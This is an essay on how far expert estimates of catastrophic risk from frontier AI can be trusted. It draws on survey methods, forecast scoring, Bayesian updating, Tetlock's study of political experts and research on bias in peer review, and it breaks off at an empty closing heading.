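# The reliability of expert judgement about catastrophic risk from frontier AI

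## What experts are asked, and how their answers can be checked

Catastrophic risk from frontier AI is the chance that the most capable AI systems will cause harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Nothing like this has happened yet, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Governments, companies and the public therefore rely on expert judgement.

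Experts' estimates of the risk differ widely, and readers have no obvious way to choose between them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 5% from a large sample of AI researchers in 2023. It compares this with the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in 2022. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. In February 2026, people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25%.

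One problem is that these groups answered different questions. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The 25% is for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, including AI. The AI researchers' 5% also covers disempowerment, but only if AI causes it, and most of them answered without a deadline. Comparing the three numbers therefore doesn't show who is most worried.

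### Four kinds of statement

Experts put their views of this risk on record in four main ways, and an outsider can check something different in each.

Surveys are the most familiar way of asking experts for their judgement. Katja Grace, who leads the best-known surveys of AI researchers, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the questionnaire takes 15 minutes. Surveys reach many people who have no particular stake in the debate, but nobody later scores the accuracy of each respondent's answers.

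Scored forecasts come from tournaments and panels. The organisers write a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer, forecasters give probabilities, and the organisers compare these with what happened. This works well for questions about next year, but the same tournaments also include questions about 2100, which the organisers cannot score until then.

In staff assessments, employees of the companies that build the models judge how much a model speeds up their own work, or how dangerous it could be in the wrong hands. The company then publishes some of these judgements in a system card, which reports the tests of a model at its release, or in a risk report, a periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Employees see models and test results that outsiders do not, but they also work for the company they are assessing.

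Named experts also give their personal views in public warnings. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from the models available today low. A developer that rates its current model as low-risk may therefore completely agree with an employee who fears what will come in eight years.

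### Outcomes that readers confuse

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define, and the one journalists prefer for headlines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that the headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". But the survey questions covered more than extinction. In one version, researchers estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

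Disempowerment of that kind means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. How bad this would be depends on what takes control instead. Because the survey combines extinction and disempowerment in one question, an answer of 5% doesn't show how much of that probability is for extinction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on a newer round of the survey with a higher median, warns readers about this. News reports of expert warnings can also blur the two outcomes. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which Chivers (2026) reported under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

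A third definition treats a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, explained this definition to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Humanity could recover from such an event, so it should normally be more likely than extinction. Permanent disempowerment without mass death would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

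A developer's capability threshold is a level of ability rather than a harm. The company fixes it in advance, for example as the ability to give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A model can cross the threshold without hurting anyone, because the safeguards work or because nobody tries to misuse the model. A model below every threshold can also do damage that the company did not think to test for.

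Accounts of an expert's estimate can omit or change its dates and conditions as easily as its outcome. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) places the danger in "this decade", but the article below it gives Hubinger's actual period, the next decade, which runs to 2036. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two more personal estimates that are not directly comparable. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave no date for his in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave his for the next three years, conditional on no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

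### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, because three in ten such days should be dry. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs.

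Calibration alone is a weak test, so forecasting researchers usually add the Brier score. This is the average, across all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Two forecasters give the chance of rain each morning for ten days, and it rains on seven of them. The first says 70% every day, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each wet day and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each dry day, so her Brier score, the average penalty, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The second says 90% on the seven wet days and 10% on the three dry days. His penalty is 0.01 every day, so his Brier score is also 0.01. He is worse calibrated than she is, since it rained on all of his 90% days, but his forecasts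 are more useful because they distinguish wet days from dry ones, while hers reflect only how often it rains overall.

Scoring doesn't help much with a single event in the distant future. Suppose that two experts give 25% and 0.38% for the same AI catastrophe by 2100, and that the century ends without it. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0625 and about 0.00001. The second expert scores better, but the first also gave a 75% chance of no catastrophe, so the outcome is only weak evidence about whose forecast was more accurate. If the event is human extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

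### Changing one's mind by the right amount

There is another check, and it does not require waiting for the outcome. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should move a belief. In words: the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In symbols:

O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

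Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". O is the odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

Studies of experts measure belief updating by comparing an expert's revised probability with the one her earlier answers imply. Suppose an expert gives a hypothesis a 20% probability, which is odds of 1 to 4, and says before a test that a certain result is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If that result occurs, her odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If she reports 25%, she has moved much less than her own stated beliefs require, and a researcher who recorded her earlier answers can show this without knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

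Bayes' rule does not determine what probability a person should start from. If one person starts at 25% and another at 0.38%, and both see the same evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the first should move to 50% and the second to a little over 1%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than forty, even though both reasoned correctly.

The rule also shows that a century without the catastrophe would be weak evidence about which view was right. Such a century has a probability of 0.75 on the 25% view and 0.9962 on the 0.38% view, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.33. An observer who began by finding the two views equally credible would, in 2100, favour the optimistic one by only about 57 to 43. Decisions about which experts to trust therefore have to be based on something other than the final result.

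### Wording, and who answers

Elicitation is the procedure for getting a judgement, usually a probability, from an expert, and it can distort that judgement. A framing effect occurs when the wording or format of a question changes people's answers even though the content is the same. For example, an operation sounds better when described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. Grace and colleagues look for framing effects by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of their respondents, so that any systematic difference between the groups must come from the version they saw.

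Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. AI Impacts distinguishes between respondents who skip a question or drop out, whom the organisers can count, and people who never take part, whose opinions the organisers have to infer. The direction of the bias is not obvious, because researchers who fear AI may be keener to reply, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

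### What good judgement needs

However well a question is worded and a sample chosen, the answers are useful only if the people giving them have some skill at the task. Psychologists know a fair amount about when such skill develops. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about this, but they mostly agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions in minutes.

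Kahneman and Klein argue that expertise depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between signs an expert could notice and what happens next. The expert must also have the chance to learn those links, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses had seen many infants and learned what became of them. A trader who picks individual shares is in a much worse position, because if public information predicted the price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term forecasts of political events in the same class, and call such environments "zero-validity". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe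 the general principle, that expertise appears only under specifiable conditions, as a consensus going back to the 1990s.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure after each interview that he could tell how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, yet he kept feeling sure. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that people often feel confident because their evidence is consistent, even when there is little of it. The Los Angeles Times quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. This is testimony about their sincerity and doesn't establish whether they are right.

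A long-run AI catastrophe meets neither condition. No one has repeatedly watched AI systems approach a takeover and learned which signs came before the bad cases. Feedback will arrive once at most, possibly decades from now. The people who collect these forecasts admit the difficulty. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of deep learning, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

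If experts lack the conditions for skilled judgement here, an estimate of 0.38% is no more reliable than one of 25%. Confident dismissal of the risk is then as poorly supported as confident alarm, so doubts about experts' skill are no reason for reassurance.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas an expert on AI risk can reason step by step or build a model. They grant that statistical formulas often beat human judges where the regularities are weak, but the requirements they list for a formula include a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete. For an AI catastrophe, the similar cases do not exist. That leaves explicit argument, which outsiders can at least inspect for bad premises and missing evidence even when they cannot score its conclusion. They cannot inspect a bare percentage from a questionnaire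 in this way.

Experts have more evidence to use when they forecast what AI systems will be able to do. If they are asked whether a model will reach a given score on a given test by the end of next year, they can consult past trends, find out on a known date whether they were right, and try again. The conditions are still only partly met. Feedback takes months or years, while the nurse gets it within days. Trends also break, and some questions have no clear answer. The AI Impacts surveys, for instance, count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so people can disagree about a task's feasibility when no laboratory has tried it.

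A good record on such questions may not carry over to other kinds of question. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, which they think is normal. Auditors, for example, can be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks can carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI researcher who has predicted test scores correctly for five years running has earned some trust about the sixth, but predicting what the systems behind those scores would do to humanity by 2100 is a different task that nobody has practised.

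## Political experts whose forecasts failed, 1984 to 2003

The best-known study of how experts react when events prove them wrong is about politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in the mid-1980s, published parts of it in articles in 1998 and 1999, and reported it in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recorded what specialists expected, waited for the outcome, and then asked them what they now believed. Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasting as a zero-validity environment, so the study also shows how much expertise helps where the conditions for it are poor.

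In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that during the Cold War, American liberals worried that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, though America could contain it. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet almost everyone felt afterwards that they had been right in some way. People can't learn from outcomes if any outcome can confirm any theory, so Tetlock decided to score experts' forecasts.

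### The forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience. They had made 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, though other accounts give 28,000. The larger number probably counts the probability of each outcome as a separate forecast, since each question had three possible outcomes and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

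In a typical question, Tetlock asked experts whether a government would lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. In another, he asked whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts divided ten points among the three outcomes, so seven points meant a probability of 70%. Tetlock asked them about their own specialism and about other areas so he could check whether the specialism helped.

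He scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates what happens from what doesn't.

On average, the experts barely did better than random guessing, the lowest benchmark, and Tschoegl and Armstrong note that they frequently did worse. Random guessing gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, and Tetlock compares it to a chimpanzee throwing darts. The experts also did worse than simple rules that predict more of the same, and much worse than statistical models that forecast a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. One reason is that they overestimated the probability that the status quo would change. They were also overconfident, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

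Specialists were no more accurate than professionals forecasting outside their own field. Both did much better than Berkeley undergraduates, whose performance Collins calls "truly woeful". Some knowledge of politics therefore helped a good deal, but expertise on the country in question added almost nothing.

### How far the experts moved

Tetlock also tested how well experts updated their beliefs. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely a given outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he asked again how confident they were in their view. He then compared their answers with the confidence they should have had, which he calculated from their earlier answers using Bayes' rule.

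Suppose that a Soviet specialist in 1988 is 80% confident that the system is stable and gives 20% to the rival view that it is falling apart. She says that the Communist Party has a 20% chance of losing power within five years if she is right, and an 80% chance if her rivals are right. The party then loses power. This outcome was four times likelier under the rival view, so she must divide her odds by four:

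4/1 × 0.20/0.80 = 1/1

Her confidence should fall from 80% to 50%. That is a large drop, but it follows entirely from numbers she gave herself.

Since she admits a 20% chance that her view is wrong, she should have put the probability that the party would lose power at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%. Tetlock found that almost all experts instead calculated the odds as if their own reading of the situation were certainly right, which in her case gives 20%. This may explain some of their overconfidence.

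Tetlock divided his experts by thinking style into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that after a failed forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required and foxes by 59%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

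By these averages, the Soviet specialist, who should drop 30 points from 80%, would drop to about 74% if she were a hedgehog and about 62% if she were a fox. The difference grows as more results come in. If her next forecast succeeds, and that success was four times as likely if her view is right as if it is wrong, the two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would therefore be back at 80%. The fox would be at about 77% and the hedgehog at about 88%. After one more failure and one more success, the hedgehog would be at about 93%, more certain than when she started even though half her forecasts had failed.

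### Belief-system defences

Experts who had revised their beliefs too little usually had an explanation. Tetlock calls these explanations belief-system defences, and LeCompte lists seven. Politicians and commentators outside the study use them too, and some of the examples here come from them.

- The conditions were not met. The forecast contained an "if", and the "if" never came true, so the theory has not had a proper test. Conservatives who had thought the Soviet system incapable of change said that American pressure had forced it to change, which left open what it would have done by itself.
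- Something from outside interfered. After the American election of 2016, many people who had expected Hillary Clinton to win blamed the FBI director's letter about her emails, which he sent eleven days before the vote.
- It almost happened. Winston Churchill insisted that the Gallipoli campaign, which nearly ended his career, had almost worked, and some historians agree with him.
- It will still happen. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, describes experts on the Iraq War who said that time would prove them right.
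- Nobody can predict politics. By the end of the study, some forecasters who had begun by thinking they were good at it sounded like sceptics about all forecasting.
- It was the right mistake. Experts on Iraq also said that theirs had been the correct error to make in the circumstances, since erring in the other direction would have been worse.
- It was bad luck. The forecast was sound, and the less likely outcome came up. The best political experts in 2016 gave Clinton about 70%, and they could reasonably say this after she lost.

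Any of these can be true. Forecasters who gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning in 2016 gave Donald Trump a 30% chance, and events with a 30% chance happen often. The most overconfident experts gave Clinton a 95% or 98% chance. They could also claim bad luck, but far less convincingly, because Trump's victory was fifteen times as probable on the 70% forecast as on the 98% one. An honest expert may also learn something after the event that makes it weaker evidence than she had assumed. If the Soviet specialist discovers that a freak accident brought the party down, she may quite reasonably lower her confidence only from 80% to 70%.

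But freak accidents and narrow margins also produce successes, so an expert who discounts results for good reasons should discount welcome ones about as often as unwelcome ones. The foxes' figures of 60% and 59% fit that pattern, and the hedgehogs' 80% and 19% do not. Collins also points out that experts commonly pleaded a near miss for themselves, but almost none excused a rival on the same grounds. The subtitle of Tetlock's 1998 article is *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*. I think the experts are at fault for this one-sidedness, not for using any particular defence.

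### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock looked for traits that separated the better forecasters from the worse. Years of experience made no difference, and neither did being liberal or conservative, optimistic or pessimistic. The one consistent pattern was in how people thought. He called the two extremes foxes and hedgehogs, after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog might be a Marxist, a libertarian or an environmentalist who expects imminent collapse. Foxes distrust grand theories, look for flaws in their own analogies and change their minds more easily.

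Tetlock placed people between these extremes by asking about their habits of thought. In his earlier work, he took some of the questions from a psychological scale that measures the need for closure, which is a wish for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. He expected people who scored high on it to prefer simple explanations and to defend failed forecasts by arguing that the predicted event had almost happened. The labels are convenient but a little crude, since Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe the two groups as overlapping in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

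Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, for short-range and long-range forecasts. The weakest results came from hedgehogs making long-range forecasts in their own specialism. Their extra knowledge seems to have given them more ways to defend their big idea. Even the foxes, however, did much worse than the statistical models.

The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs gained more from averaging because they made large errors in opposite directions, which cancelled out. But if everyone on a panel holds the same big idea, averaging their answers will leave its error in place.

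Tschoegl and Armstrong think hedgehogs are useful because they help show the range of possible outcomes. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn this range as well as the most likely outcome. He and Armstrong describe the managers' strategy as talking to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog. A hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus is no longer useful in this way. The strategy is a good reason to listen to hedgehogs, but not to believe any one of them. Tetlock credits hedgehogs with foreseeing the civil war in Yugoslavia and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, but they also wrongly predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries.

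Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they imagined detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them divide the question into scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Their probabilities had added up to 1 for the simple question, but now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once they had imagined it. When the experts scaled their probabilities back to a total of 1, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

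### Was the test fair?

Tetlock tried several scoring adjustments that might help the hedgehogs. He adjusted for question difficulty, but this helped foxes as well. He gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but too many of the hedgehogs' bold forecasts had failed. Partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only an implausibly generous amount closed it. Some hedgehogs objected that their theories were about long-term trends and needed more time. But their theories were incompatible, so only a few could turn out to be right. When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in 2011, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of his arguments had already been considered in the book or in a 2010 journal symposium.

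The comparison with random guessing is more open to criticism. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had admired the book in *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), argued in Econlib (2007) that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock deliberately left out what he called "dumb questions", which any expert would get right. The three answer options also helped random guessers by ruling out absurd forecasts, such as growth of a million per cent.

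Caplan is right that this makes the experts look worse against chance than they would on a wider range of questions. It explains much less about why they lost to simple rules applied to the same questions, and Collins regards those rules as the proper standard. Collins's excuse for the experts is that they had nothing at stake in filling in a questionnaire and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. That excuse also applies to the updating test, because a hasty guess about how likely an outcome is under a rival view makes a poor benchmark. But haste alone would not obviously make people update more after successes than after failures.

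Popular accounts of Tetlock's book tend to repeat only its comparison of experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* calls the book a devastating critique of experts, and the British politician Michael Gove cited its findings when he campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, which most experts advised against. Tetlock objects to this use of his work. He and Gardner write that cynics cite the average result to justify "populist know-nothingism" and overlook the differences between experts. He also told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are poor at forecasting but very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options.

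The study also does not show that politics is unpredictable. *Judging Judgment* (2010), from the symposium on the book, argues that some forecasting models have beaten both experts and rival models on complex political events, in peer-reviewed tests as well as in government and business. Tetlock's tournaments for the American intelligence agencies, which began in 2011, suggested that organisers can find and train unusually good forecasters.

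### Beyond politics

Armstrong reviewed about a dozen small studies in 1980 and also concluded that expertise beyond a low threshold did not make forecasts more accurate. But the hedgehogs' 19% and the foxes' 59% come from one group of political commentators. Commentators can argue for decades about why a government fell, and sounding certain helps them on television. The numbers might be very different in a field where a rival can repeat the experiment.

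Tetlock also found that people who did well on short-range forecasts did well on long-range ones and on questions outside their own field. This is more encouraging than Kahneman and Klein's warning about carrying confidence from short-term tasks to long-term ones. But every forecast he scored had come due by 2003, so "long-range" meant less than twenty years, and the questions were about things like elections and economic growth, which have happened many times. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 covers a much longer period and concerns something that has never happened.

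The experts' habit of predicting too much change does not justify discounting every dramatic forecast about AI. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. In a field that is already changing quickly, a rule that assumes current trends will continue also predicts continued rapid change.

The Canadian exercise gives a better reason for caution. A detailed story about how AI could escape human control, or about how everything will turn out well, may make that outcome feel more likely without adding any evidence. Open-minded readers may be more vulnerable to this effect.

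Scoring rules also do not account for how much damage a catastrophe would do. Two dangers can each have a 1% probability while one would do a thousand times as much damage as the other, and a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is little evidence of whether she can tell which is worse. *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to a 2022 article by Tetlock and colleagues, argues that expert judgement fails to reflect tail risk, the risk from rare and extreme events, and that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods for assessing it.

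The updating test would be quite easy to apply to AI researchers. A researcher could estimate now how likely some development is in the next two years if her view of the danger is right, and how likely it is if her critics are right. After two years, those estimates and whether the development occurred would show how much she should have changed her view.

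## Scientists judging evidence against their own theories

Scientists can repeat each other's experiments, so they might give up a failing theory more readily than the political experts in Tetlock's study did. But when researchers show scientists versions of a study that differ only in their results, the scientists tend to judge the version whose results they dislike more harshly. This isn't clearly a mistake, since someone who knows a subject well has good reason to doubt a surprising result.

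### The same method with different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested behaviourist psychologists, who used rewards to change how people behave. Their critics argued that rewards can backfire. For example, a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Mahoney wrote up an invented experiment on this question and sent it to 75 referees of a behaviourist journal, who thought it was a real submission. He received 67 reviews.

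Every referee read the same introduction and description of the method. One group saw a graph in which the rewarded children stayed more interested in the puzzles. For another group, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves, so that rewards appeared to reduce the children's interest. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, each with a discussion that favoured a different side.

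The manuscript also contained an accidental error, describing eight children divided into equal groups of three, which is impossible. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 to 6, and the share of referees who noticed the error.

| Version | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
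| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, welcome discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous, unwelcome discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The numbers are rough because each group had only 12 to 14 referees. Mahoney's confidence interval for the gap in method ratings runs from about 0.3 to 3.8 points. Referees who read the same version also hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement about the method was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect, although they had predicted 0.69.

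Mahoney had no comparison group of critics, so his unwelcome result may have looked implausible to psychologists in general. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, addressed this by recruiting both sides of a dispute, but first ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences. MacCoun (1998) reports in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed the students studies of high or low quality. The students rated studies that agreed with their beliefs as better, especially when the beliefs were strong. None of them had built a career on these issues, so professional pride can't explain the result.

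Koehler's other study was a postal survey of parapsychologists and sceptics. Each person rated an invented ganzfeld experiment, a telepathy test in which one person tries to send an image to another who is cut off from ordinary sights and sounds. Koehler varied the quality of the experiment and whether it found telepathy. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the 195 parapsychologists and 30% of the 131 sceptics he wrote to replied. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their views. The sceptics did so more strongly, but the difference was only marginally significant, so the survey is weak evidence that sceptics are more biased.

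### How large the effect is

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. However, the trial measured a preference for treatments that work, which is different from loyalty to a theory.

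Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a newer experiment that used dummy submissions and an analysis planned in advance. Reviewers slightly preferred statistically significant results, but the few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects. Mahoney's gap of nearly two points on a six-point scale is therefore probably larger than is typical.

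Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) report that beliefs influenced psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty) more than undergraduates, even though only the scientists recognised when an experiment's results were weak.

MacCoun's review found strong support for the claim that people rate evidence more highly when it agrees with their views. The effect was robust among people with extreme views but hard to reproduce among moderates. He found only weak support for the idea that mixed evidence makes opponents disagree more. Scientists who read evidence against their theory may therefore revise their views too little, but they don't usually become more confident in the theory. The bias towards agreeable evidence is most likely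 in people with the firmest opinions about AI risk, whether they think the risk is high or low.

### Whether fields wait for funerals

Individual stubbornness would matter less if fields corrected it. The physicist Max Planck thought they did so slowly, because a new truth wins acceptance only when its opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in American biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and used a text-matching algorithm to define the 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had worked. They compared publications before and after each death with those in 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

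After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among everyone else's papers, those in the top 1% by citations increased by about 38%, while those in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists keep their position "a bit too long". But nobody measured what the stars believed or how they treated contrary evidence. The stars rarely controlled funding or journals directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government funding panel and another three had edited a journal. The newcomers also worked on mainstream questions and did not overturn the field's findings. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge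 a leading figure. They add that earlier tests found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

The study is therefore weak evidence that eminent scientists refuse to change their minds, and better evidence that they affect who joins a field. Members of a field may agree partly because people who would have disagreed stayed out of it. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, since Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to sciences that depend on very large teams and expensive equipment.

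### When distrust is reasonable

Koehler recognised that the scientists he studied might not have been irrational. If a theory has a lot of evidence behind it, a study that contradicts the theory is somewhat more likely to have gone wrong.

Suppose two scientists read about an experiment on telepathy. Before they see the result, both think there is a 90% chance that the experiment is sound. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that telepathy exists, and her colleague thinks there is a 50% chance. For simplicity, assume that a sound experiment always gives the right answer, and that a flawed one reports telepathy half the time whether or not telepathy exists.

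The experiment appears to detect telepathy. The sceptic had put the probability that it would be sound and give this result at 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that it would be flawed and give this result at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For her, the probability that it is flawed is now 0.05 / 0.059, or 85%. Her colleague's figures were 0.45 and 0.05, so for him the probability of a flaw is still 10%. They now disagree sharply about the quality of the same experiment, although both have reasoned correctly.

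But the sceptic must also raise her probability that telepathy exists. The result had a 95% chance if telepathy exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds by 19, which raises her probability from 1% to 16%. If a second laboratory gets the same result, her probability rises to 78%, and after a third success to 99%, provided any flaws in the experiments are independent. She could reasonably distrust the first experiment, but not after many good replications.

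This also partly excuses Mahoney's referees, because someone who finds a result surprising has reason to search harder for mistakes. It is a weaker excuse for marking down a method that the manuscript described in full, since a surprising result is mainly evidence of a fault missing from the description.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Imre Lakatos defended resistance to contrary evidence on broader grounds. Every good theory faces results it can't yet explain, so scientists who abandoned theories at the first anomaly would never develop one. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers treat an anomaly as a puzzle to solve within the theory. *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (2013) describes this as everyday scientific practice, and warns of the opposite fault of endlessly inventing alternative explanations without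 settling on one.

Lakatos added that, although scientists may protect a theory's central claims by changing other assumptions, the changes should lead to new predictions, and some of those should come true. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. They later tried the same explanation for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found the planet they proposed, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it. Defending Newton's theory was reasonable at first in both cases, but it became much less so after decades of failed searches for the second planet.

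### Where the defence fails

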